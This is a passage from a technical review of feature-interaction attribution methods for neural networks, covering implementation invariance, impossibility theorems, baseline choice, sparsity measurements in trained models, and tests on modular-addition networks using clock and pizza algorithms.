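Both reasons are good ones for the stated purpose of understanding the network's input-output behaviour. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that, without the axiom, attributions might carry information about the implementation, such as its architecture. But an attribution meant to be faithful to the network's mechanism should carry some of that information.

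DeepLIFT, an older method that scores single features, violates the axiom. It passes scores back through the network unit by unit. In its simplest form, it compares the network's activations on the baseline and the actual input, divides the change in each unit's output by the change in that unit's total input, and multiplies these ratios along each path. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that these ratios don't obey the chain rule, which makes intermediate steps drop out of the result for ordinary gradients.

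In B, revealing all three features moves the inner unit's total input from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. The final unit has the same ratio. Feature 3 passes through only the final unit and gets 1/2, while features 1 and 2 pass through both units and get 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 each. In A, the only unit's total input rises from −2 to 1, which gives a ratio of 1/3, so every feature gets 1/3.

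| Network | Unit for "1 and 2" | Dividend of {1, 2} | Shapley values | DeepLIFT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| B | yes | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| C | yes | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

DeepLIFT detects the grouping in B but misses it in C, where the two inner units together pass on the whole change in z₁ + z₂. A method must violate implementation invariance to be mechanistically faithful, but violating it does not guarantee faithfulness.

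### Retraining usually changes the function

Implementation invariance also gives limited protection against chance differences between training runs, because retrained networks rarely compute exactly the same function. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and one network returns the first while another returns the second. The networks make the same predictions on all the data, but masking one of the features makes their outputs differ, so their value functions and scores differ too.

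Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) base a theorem on such cases in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They ask whether a ranking of single features by overall importance can have three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution scores do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair. When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, the attribution scores of equally good models can rank two of them in opposite orders. A ranking that is both complete and stable puts the two features in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

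The result concerns one ranking shared by many retrained models. It doesn't restrict the scores for a single fixed network, and "faithful" here means only agreement with that network's attribution scores, which may be poor. The same argument would apply to a ranking of interactions if two trained networks ranked two groups in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over independently trained models and reporting ties. This gives a stable account of what such models tend to learn, but not of the one model that a bank or hospital has deployed.

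### Inputs that nobody masked

Universal matching guarantees the right output on every masked input, but people often ask about other inputs. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that using single-feature scores to answer such questions can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers methods that satisfy linearity and efficiency (which the paper calls completeness), including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard application of Shapley values to machine learning. It requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

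A case with one feature shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The functions f and g both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by efficiency the feature scores 1 in each. But f is rising at the input, while g is falling after peaking at 1.5 halfway between the baseline and the input. Suppose someone who sees a score of 1 predicts with probability q that a small increase in the feature will raise the output, and otherwise predicts that it will lower the output. The prediction is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for g. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would for someone who never saw the score.

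The theorem shows that the inference fails on some models in the class, not that scores are uninformative about every network people train. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both axioms, and the theorem concerns what cannot be inferred from their scores. It therefore doesn't show that the two axioms conflict, although Caraker and colleagues summarise it that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), similarly describes the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

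Scoring groups of features removes a different limitation, which is error on the masked inputs themselves. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the error of single-feature scores when a model contains overlapping products. The smallest case of this kind is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 0 or 1. For any scores given to the three features, the absolute errors over the eight masked inputs add up to at least 2. Giving feature 2 a score of 1 and the others 0 achieves that minimum. Giving the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} a score of 1 each reduces the error to zero.

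Some of the limitation comes back if the index has a maximum order. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that Faith-Shap with maximum order k supports every test of a hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has interactions above order k. For example, a majority vote of three features and their plain average have identical Faith-Shap scores for k = 2: 1/3 for each feature and 0 for each pair. But with two features visible, the vote outputs 1 and the average outputs 2/3. Enouen and Liu's positive result doesn't contradict the example of f and g, because it assumes the scores are known at every input, while in that example they are known at only one.

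Two different value functions always have different full tables of dividends, because each function can be reconstructed from its table. For three continuous features, though, a table covers only the eight corners of a box between the baseline and the input. The functions f and g have the same full table, with a constant of 0 and a single dividend of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend specifying the question first, then running the model on inputs that bear on it directly. For the loan applicant, that means raising the income entry and running the model again.

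### How hiding a feature changes every score

The scores also depend on how features are hidden. Instead of setting the hidden features to a fixed baseline, one can draw their values from the data and average the outputs. Drawing them without regard to the visible features gives the marginal value function, while drawing only from cases that match the visible features gives the conditional one. Sarpong and Commey note that these two functions agree only when the features are independent.

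Suppose a model returns x₁x₂. In the data, both features are 1 in half of the cases and both are 0 in the other half. The next table lists four explanations of the model's output for the input (1, 1).

| Values for hidden features | v, none visible | v, one visible | v, both visible | Dividend of each feature | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
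| Baseline of 0.5, the average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Every row uses the same model and input and satisfies all seven axioms, but the pair's dividend ranges from 1 to −0.5. With a baseline of 0, the interaction is positive because the product needs both features. Under the conditional rule, it is negative because either feature reveals the other, so seeing the second one adds nothing. Enouen and Liu call the first kind synergy and the second redundancy.

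The conditional rule runs the model only on combinations that occur in the data, where x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ are all equal. A model that returns x₁ and never uses feature 2 therefore gets the same last row, with a score of 0.5 for feature 2. The dummy axiom still holds, but only for v. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) describes the conditional rule as the one that fully accounts for the distribution of the features. That is a drawback for someone interested in the network, because the scores then mix the network's behavior with properties of the data.

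Fixed baselines avoid this mixture, but someone has to choose one. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that most networks have a natural baseline, such as a black image for object recognition. With a black baseline, masking a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so every group that contains it scores 0, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that a neutral reference point rarely exists and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

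The choice of baseline can have a large effect on the value function. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which approximates interaction scores for networks that classify molecules, reports that the function's standard deviation is about 0.2 when hidden atoms take average feature values and about 6.5 when all their features are set to 1. The paper calls Shapley values robust to the baseline, but it only compares the approximation with the exact scores under one baseline at a time, so it doesn't test whether the scores change between baselines.

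*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), from Zhang's group, trains baseline values to remove most of the original interactions without introducing many new ones. It measures these interactions with Harsanyi dividends, so meeting this criterion isn't independent evidence that the dividends are faithful. Madsen and colleagues argue that a model's response to an unfamiliar mask reflects extrapolation, not the role of the hidden feature, so they train their language model Steerling-8B on text with masked tokens. This makes the masked outputs more meaningful, but two models trained this way could still share a value function and compute it differently.

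In one setting, Zhang and colleagues mask image classifiers by replacing blocks of values in an early layer instead of the input. Each location in that layer already combines information from neighbouring pixels. Two networks that agree on every image could then have different value functions, because that layer may differ between them. The scores therefore depend on the implementation, but only through that one layer. The proposition still applies to networks whose value functions also agree under this masking.

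### Interactions as a property of the whole network

Zhang and colleagues support their view that interactions are "encoded by the entire ANN" by noting that interactions recur across inputs and models, whereas individual neurons don't transfer in the same way. They suggest that interactions may therefore be a more fundamental aspect of what a network represents.

If "encoded" means that the network's outputs can be written as a sum of interactions, the claim is true, but it is equally true of a lookup table. If it means that the network computes its output by detecting those groups of features, the claim needs evidence about the mechanism, which the sparsity proof by Zhang and colleagues can't supply. The proof uses only average outputs, so, as they say, they don't have to consider architecture or parameters. They suggest that similar patterns may emerge in other kinds of black-box systems,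 because the proof depends on no specific architecture. This generality is a strength in a theorem about functions, but a conclusion that holds for A, B and C alike can't be evidence for one account of how they work over another.

Transfer between models has the same limitation. Networks that do well on the same task should have similar outputs, and if they also respond similarly to masking, their dividends will be similar whatever happens inside. Shared interactions are thus good evidence that networks have learned similar behaviour. The experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe measure transfer for interactions but not for neurons, so they don't establish a contrast between the two either. Even if neurons transfer poorly, this could be because different networks implement similar functions in different ways, which the proposition allows.

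Outputs could still help identify a network's mechanism if training reliably led to one implementation of each function, but that would be an empirical fact about training, not a consequence of the axioms. Madsen and colleagues warn that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their internal mechanisms, and researchers have found trained networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms.

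"More fundamental" is a reasonable description for some purposes. Someone comparing what two networks have learned may want an account that leaves out their wiring, as a specification describes what a program does without giving its code. Zhang and colleagues call interactions an analytical lens, and concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network models. This is more cautious than calling the interactions primitive inference patterns that the network encodes.

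Suppose the input has a fixed baseline and the network's last layer adds up weighted hidden units. A non-zero dividend I(S) then proves that at least one of those units depends on every feature in S. If each unit ignored at least one feature in S, the dividend of S would be 0 for every unit by the dummy axiom, and 0 in total by linearity. A non-zero dividend doesn't show which unit depends on all of S, or in what order the network combines the features. A dividend of 0 doesn't rule out such a unit, since B has one for features 1 and 2 although their dividend is 0.

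## Measurements of interactions in trained networks

No axiom guarantees that interactions are sparse or recur across inputs, so researchers have to measure both. Ren and colleagues made a preliminary measurement of sparsity on text classifiers in 2021. Li and Zhang carried out the first systematic test in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). They considered it possible that a dividend is "just a mathematical transformation" of the outputs and represents nothing the network has learned.

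### Four tests

Li and Zhang argue that if a network has learned real concepts, a few interactions should account for its output on any one input. The same interactions should recur on other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should usually push the classification in one direction. Li and Zhang trained networks on six datasets, including tic-tac-toe endgames, photographs of faces and point clouds of motorbikes.

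| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of interactions above 5% of the largest score | About 20 to 80 per input |
| Transfer between inputs | Share of an input's salient interactions that appear in a dictionary of the most frequent ones for its category | More than 60–80%, with 30 to 100 dictionary entries |
| Transfer between networks | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in another | 0.5 to 0.95, against less than 0.05 for random sets |
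| Discrimination | Share of inputs on which an interaction has its more common sign | Usually above 0.8 |

For the dictionary, the threshold for a salient interaction is 10% of the largest score, up from 5%. The overlap between networks rises from 0.5 to 0.95 as the first network's list is restricted to its strongest interactions. The discrimination score can't fall below 0.5, and an interaction that is salient on only one input automatically scores 1. Frequent interactions get more weight, which limits that problem.

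The comparison with random sets makes the overlap look more impressive than it is, because the random sets include groups of every size. Ten features form 1,023 non-empty groups, but only 55 of these have one or two members. Suppose each of two networks has 30 salient interactions, drawn at random from those 55. On average, 55% of one network's list would also be on the other's. If the interactions were drawn from all 1,023 groups, the figure would be 3%. A shared tendency toward small groups could therefore produce an overlap of 0.5 by itself. At the highest threshold, it could even produce an overlap near 1 if the strongest scores belong to single features that every network uses.

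The experiments with corrupted training data are more convincing. Li and Zhang gave random labels to some training examples in a dataset for locating a device from wifi signals. As the share of random labels grew, the dictionary covered fewer of the network's interactions, and the signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. The dividends still reproduced every output exactly, as they always do, so transfer and discrimination measure something that matching doesn't.

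In another experiment, Li and Zhang recoloured pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red. A network could then classify the pictures by colour alone, and groups of several patches contributed a smaller share of the total interaction strength. One would expect this if the scores follow what a network has learned to do. They nevertheless conclude that it is hard to call interactions an essential explanation of the network.

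### Larger models, ten features

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the measurements to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, a classifier of point clouds. They used 1,000 images, 100 sentences and 100 point clouds of motorbikes. They extracted AND and OR interactions, allowing an error of 2% of the average difference between the outputs for intact and fully masked inputs. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, out of 2,048 possible scores for an image or sentence and 1,024 for a point cloud with nine features. This average stayed fairly stable as the models grew, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that sparsity is intrinsic to what networks learn.

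They then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and added a constant to correct the average error. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average output, and negative for worse ones. Across the models, R² was 0.997 ± 0.002. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the 100 largest terms of their Fourier expansion would reach an R² of only about 0.43, so the outputs of these networks on masked inputs are clearly far from random.

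To measure transfer between inputs, Zhang and colleagues divided 50 photographs of people with eyeglasses into nine parts, such as the forehead, nose and chin. A dictionary of the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a typical photograph, compared with 68.7% for motorbikes, also divided into nine parts. They tested each dictionary on the same inputs they built it from, so its coverage of new inputs could be lower. A dictionary of 100 is also large for nine features. It has room for all 81 possible interactions of order 1 or 2 (9 single features, plus an AND and an OR for each of the 36 pairs), whichever ones the network uses.

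In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested which interactions generalise to new data. They split a set of training images in half and trained one VGG-16 image classifier on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second, with the same sign. Weighted by strength, more than 70% of first-order interactions were generalisable, but only 32.75% of sixth-order ones were. The share was 42.7% for positive interactions and 31.6% for negative ones.

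They also followed a network through 256 passes over its training data. Early in training, medium- and high-order interactions weakened while low-order ones strengthened. Once the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order interactions strengthened again.

Comparing the halves is a reasonable way to detect memorisation, since a pattern that one network memorised from its own images is unlikely to appear in the other. But the drop in agreement between order 1 and order 6 has at least two other possible causes. Noise in the outputs makes a dividend of order 6 more than five times as uncertain as one of order 1, so real agreement is harder to detect. Chance agreement is also less likely at order 6, because ten features form 210 groups of that size but only 10 of size 1.

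### What stays visible

The small number of features affects how all these counts should be interpreted. For images, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer into 25 blocks and choose the ten with the highest average activation. They never mask the other 15, so the "fully masked" image still shows most of the picture. For text, they choose ten meaningful words or phrases by hand.

Leaving features visible mixes different orders together. Let B be the set of features that always stay visible. The measured dividend of a group S is then

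Σ over R⊆B of I(S∪R),

where I is the dividend one would get by treating all the features as maskable. With 15 blocks always visible, the score of a single pair adds up 32,768 dividends, for groups of between two and seventeen blocks. Many of those dividends could be large and cancel one another. A network that looks sparse and low-order on ten chosen blocks may be neither on the whole image.

### Interactions that language models share

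Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* whether different language models rely on the same interactions. They gave pairs of models the same prompt, chose ten meaningful words as features and explained each model's score for the same next word. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign in both.

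Each pair of models shared only 2 to 22 interactions on average, while 58 to 78 appeared in just one of the two. Among the newer models, including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the shared interactions still accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. They tended to involve fewer words and to push the score in the same direction, while the unshared ones largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of stable patterns.

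These percentages compare net effects, and cancellation makes the shared part look larger. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to the score, and the unshared ones add 5 and subtract 4. The net effects are 3 and 1, so the shared interactions account for 75% of the score. But the unshared ones make up 9 of the 12 units of absolute strength. Calling the unshared interactions noise assumes that their effects matter only when every word is visible. When some words are masked, the same interactions may no longer cancel.

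For each prompt, Lou and colleagues picked a next word that both models ranked highly, which also favours agreement because it leaves out the cases where the models disagree most. Two of the older models with low agreement, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, were trained to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, so the difference in training task could explain part of the gap. Lou and colleagues describe the study as a first step, limited to small samples and single-word predictions, with no closed or very large models.

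### Lists that depend on the starting point

Some of the disagreement between models may come from the extraction method. When Chen and colleagues extracted two lists of interactions from the same network and sentence, the lists overlapped by only 21%. In the comparison of language models, shared interactions make up at most about a quarter of each list. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different networks and settings. But without repeated extractions from each model, we can't tell how many of the unshared interactions come from the model and how many from the optimiser.

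Chen and colleagues attribute the different lists to local minima with similar penalties. But the penalty is a convex function of the variables that divide the output between ANDs and ORs, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. If the lists differ, either several explanations are equally good or the optimiser stopped too early. Longer runs would fix only the second problem. Plain Harsanyi dividends avoid both, because a formula determines them from v.

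This uncertainty affects the transfer results more than the fit. Two different lists of 100 interactions can both reproduce a network's outputs almost perfectly, but the claim that a network encodes a particular interaction is justified only if that interaction appears each time the extraction is repeated.

### Longer inputs and a different basis

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, independently found sparsity using parities as building blocks. *SPEX* treats each word or sentence as a feature and assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. It runs the model on carefully designed masks, which combine the coefficients into many separate sums. When a sum contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks changes its sign in a pattern that identifies the group of features. An error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy lines, makes this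 identification reliable. *SPEX* can handle about 1,000 features, which takes roughly 40,000 runs of the model.

The authors prefer parities to ANDs partly because a Fourier expansion doesn't amplify noise in the outputs the way dividends do. They acknowledge that the method can fail when the coefficients aren't sparse.

The researchers tested it on film reviews and on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia sentences. The next table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The number in brackets is the highest maximum order they could run.

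| Input | First-order scores | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf | *SPEX* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.95 (3) | 0.98 (3) | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.82 (2) | 0.90 (2) | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too slow | too slow | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.73 (4) | 0.84 (4) | 0.87 |
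| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.40 (3) | 0.72 (3) | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.32 (2) | 0.59 (2) | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too slow | too slow | 0.63 |

Faith-Banzhaf does slightly better than *SPEX* in three of these rows, so the newer method's main advantage is scale. Faith-Shap does worse than Faith-Banzhaf on all but the shortest reviews, but the test favours Faith-Banzhaf because R² and Faith-Banzhaf both weight every masked input equally, while Faith-Shap does not. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, the second-order Faith-Shap scores had an R² of −19, which is so low that estimation error probably also contributed.

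The number of coefficients should be read together with the fit, because a short list can also result from leaving part of the model's behaviour unexplained. For the longest reviews, *SPEX* used 82 coefficients on average, a very small fraction of those possible, but its R² was only 0.71. For the shortest, its R² was 1.00 with 370 coefficients, 37% of all possible ones, though many of the 370 may be tiny.

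Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of features had a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups made by removing one feature usually did too. They took 20 long film reviews and 20 pictures with captions and ran the earlier algorithm until R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller groups.

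ProxySPEX uses this structure to match the accuracy of the earlier algorithm with about a tenth of the model runs. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on random masks and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. Decision trees suit such hierarchies because they add one feature at a time. About 200 coefficients are enough, and the method predicts the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than single-feature scores do. Butler and colleagues couldn't include Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf in the comparison because inputs with hundreds of features have too many groups to list. The trees did badly on synthetic functions with a few large coefficients for groups of five features and none for their subgroups.

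The hierarchy may come from the choice of parities rather than from language models building complex interactions out of simpler ones. Written in parities, the AND of three features has eight terms, one for every subset of the three, and each has a coefficient of 1/8 in absolute value. This AND therefore has a perfect hierarchy of Fourier coefficients, although its only non-zero dividend belongs to the triple. Butler and colleagues limit the method to finding which combinations of inputs matter, and leave how a model computes with them to research on its internal parts.

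### Are the outputs simply low-order?

One group of researchers finds that network outputs are sparse in ANDs and ORs, and another finds that they are sparse in parities. Both results would follow if the outputs were close to a sum of effects of single features, pairs and perhaps triples. An AND of k features expands into parities of at most k features, and vice versa, so a low-order function is low-order in both forms. With ten features, a function with no effects above order 2 has at most 56 non-zero terms out of 1,024, including the constant, in either form. Both groups would find it sparse, whether or not the network detects ANDs or computes parities.

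The film reviews fit this account well. First-order scores alone reach an R² of 0.59 to 0.84, and second-order Faith-Banzhaf scores reach 0.90 to 0.96 on reviews of up to 63 words. HotpotQA fits less well, as one would expect of questions that require several facts at once. On its shortest inputs, R² rises from 0.38 for single sentences to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. An R² of 0.997 from 100 interactions would be easier to interpret next to the R² of the best second-order polynomial, which has only 56 coefficients.

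An untrained model can also compute a low-order function. A linear model with ten random weights has at most ten non-zero dividends besides the constant, and together they reproduce its outputs exactly. Two such models with unrelated weights would share most of their salient interactions by Li and Zhang's measure, which ignores signs, and about half by Lou and colleagues' measure, because random signs agree half the time.

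None of the results above includes the obvious control of repeating the measurements on untrained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from scratch and tracked its interactions, but they don't report how many it had before training. There is some reason to expect that an untrained network would also look simple. *SPEX* supports its sparsity assumption by citing a 2018 paper by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, whose title describes the map from a network's parameters to its function as "biased towards simple functions", and such a bias would exist before training. If untrained networks had equally few salient interactions, sparsity would be due to architectures and masking, and the argument that networks learn these patterns would have to rest on transfer and discrimination.

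Low order also can't explain why some groups get large scores rather than others of the same size. Annotators of HotpotQA marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and the strongest interactions that *SPEX* found matched those sentences better than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf scores did. In one example with 128 sentences, and so 341,376 possible triples, the triple with the strongest interaction was exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked.

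## Tests on networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers have worked out in detail how a few small networks compute their answers, so we can compare interaction scores with the known algorithm. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must give the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12, this works like adding hours on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network gives every candidate answer c a raw score, or logit, and picks the highest-scoring one.

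### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the possible pairs for p = 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It first memorised those pairs, and only much later learned to add the rest. From its weights and activations, they worked out that it adds by the following method, which later authors named the clock.

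1. The network places each number on a circle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way, with w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying these values, since cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). A similar formula gives the sine.
3. It compares the result with every candidate c. The logit is cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

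With a single wave, wrong answers near the peak get almost the same logit as the right one. The network therefore adds waves of five different frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer.

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. To test it further, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted combinations of sines and cosines, and the network's loss (its measure of error) rose by only 3%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the sums, the network did worse than guessing.

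### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different method in networks trained with p = 59. Attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer's input, normally uses weights that depend on the input, and this lets it multiply. Zhong and colleagues held these weights constant in some networks, so attention could only add the two representations. These networks also start with points on a circle, but their later steps differ.

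1. The network takes the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)). The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the angles, or the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative.
2. It doubles the angle, so that opposite directions give the same result. Hidden units can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.
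3. It compares the result with every candidate, which gives the logit |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)).

All midpoints for one answer lie near a line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name "pizza". The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, while a clock network got all of them right with three.

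Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the hidden layer doubles the angle. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to one direction φ and contributes to the output with the angle 2φ. The sum over all units approximates an integral, as if each unit added one thin rectangle to the area under a curve:

∫ from −π to π of ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c)).

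In the network they studied most closely, the approximation is off by 3% to 5%.

To test what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, which runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. Networks of a given width learned the pizza at low rates and switched fairly sharply to the clock as the rate increased. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

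All of these networks answered every validation example correctly, but only 34% of the trained one-layer networks placed the numbers on clean circles under a strict criterion. Many of the others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods those networks use for later study.

### The score of a pair of numbers

The two features are the numbers a and b. Let c be the right answer, and let v be 1 if the network answers c and 0 otherwise. These networks have no symbol for "no number", and 0 is a number like any other, so we can hide a number by averaging v over all the values that number can take. With both numbers visible, v is 1. With one or both hidden, the network answers c for one combination in 59, so v is 1/59. The Harsanyi dividends are therefore 1/59 for the empty group, 0 for each number alone and 58/59 for the pair.

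These scores are correct, since neither number alone gives any information about the sum. All five indices compared earlier would give the pair the same score, because there are only two features. But the scores would also be the same whether the network used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a lookup table with 3,481 entries, so they don't reveal the circles, frequencies and angles that the first two use to compute the sum.

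*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months in yet another way. The model first adds the numbers in ordinary base 10, then converts the sum to a cycle of 24, 7 or 12. If the model always gets the month right, the pair scores 11/12 under the same averaging rule, as it would for a clock network with p = 12.

The logits contain more information than the answers. The next table gives the scores for the right answer's logit, using one frequency with an amplitude of 1. The pizza algorithm's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle.

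| Output explained | Score of a | Score of b | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, any correct network | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Clock logit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pizza logit, same point | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Pizza logit, quarter turn apart | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Pizza logit, half turn apart | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.42 |

Averaging the pizza's logit over b leaves 2/(3π)·cos(w(2a−c)), which produces the single-number scores. Over all numbers and candidate answers, these single-number effects account for 18% of the variance in the pizza's logits and none in the clock's. An index applied to the logits can therefore distinguish the two formulas. This is consistent with the argument that networks with equal value functions get equal scores, because the value functions differ here.

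### How the trace can fade

In a real pizza network, this difference can be much smaller. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fitted the full logits of their pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason is that most hidden units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It adds a negative multiple of

cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c))

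to the logits, which helps the right answer most when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

This product equals half the sum of cos(w(2a−c)) and cos(w(2b−c)), so the correction is an effect of a plus an effect of b, with no interaction. These are the terms that produce the pizza's single-number scores, with the opposite sign. If the correction has the right size, both single-number scores become 0 and the pair's scores stay as they are in the table. The clock formula would then explain 99% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula 82%, which is close to what Yip and colleagues measured. Only a weak trace would remain, because the pair's score would still vary with the distance between the numbers.

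Someone who had only the interaction scores could thus wrongly conclude that this network uses the clock algorithm. The network has two internal contributions that cancel, so the single-number scores would be close to zero. Yip and colleagues could separate the contributions because they had the weights. They wrote ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2 and found that the |x|/2 term alone fits the pizza formula with an R² of 0.99.

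Zhong and colleagues had already noticed the extra waves in one of their networks and concluded that the waves played little part in its predictions, since the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy. That is fair for the network's answers, but the extra waves can still change the logits a good deal.

The frequencies show up in the logits when we look at all inputs together. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the logits for all 12,769 pairs of numbers and found only twenty large components, all from the five key frequencies. A table of interaction scores for one pair of numbers and one answer combines those components into a single number.

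### More than two numbers

With only two input numbers, there are too few interactions for sparsity to mean much. With more numbers, the clock computes a periodic function of their sum, which is one of the exceptions to sparsity that Ren, Gao and colleagues concede. How sparse it looks also depends on how we mask the numbers.

Suppose a network adds ten numbers on a 12-hour clock with a single wave, and all ten are 6, so each one moves the hand half a turn. If we hide a number by replacing it with 0, the right answer's logit is +1 when an even number of sixes is visible and −1 when an odd number is. A group of k numbers then has a dividend of (−2)ᵏ, so all 1,024 dividends are non-zero, and 386 exceed 5% of the largest in absolute value. If we instead hide a number by averaging the logit over all twelve values it could take, the logit is 0 whenever any number is hidden, so only the full group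 has a non-zero dividend.

The same network uses the same method in both cases. The second result is as sparse as possible, but its one interaction has the highest possible order, which Ren, Gao and colleagues would regard as a sign of overfitting. Here the order is high because a sum depends on every number in it.

The choice of building blocks can affect what researchers find inside a network as well as how they explain its outputs. Networks trained on multiplication modulo p seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this resulted from using the Fourier transform suited to addition. When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of one fixed number modulo p, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Relabelling the numbers by exponent revealed only a few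 frequencies and a clock-like method.

### One algorithm or two?

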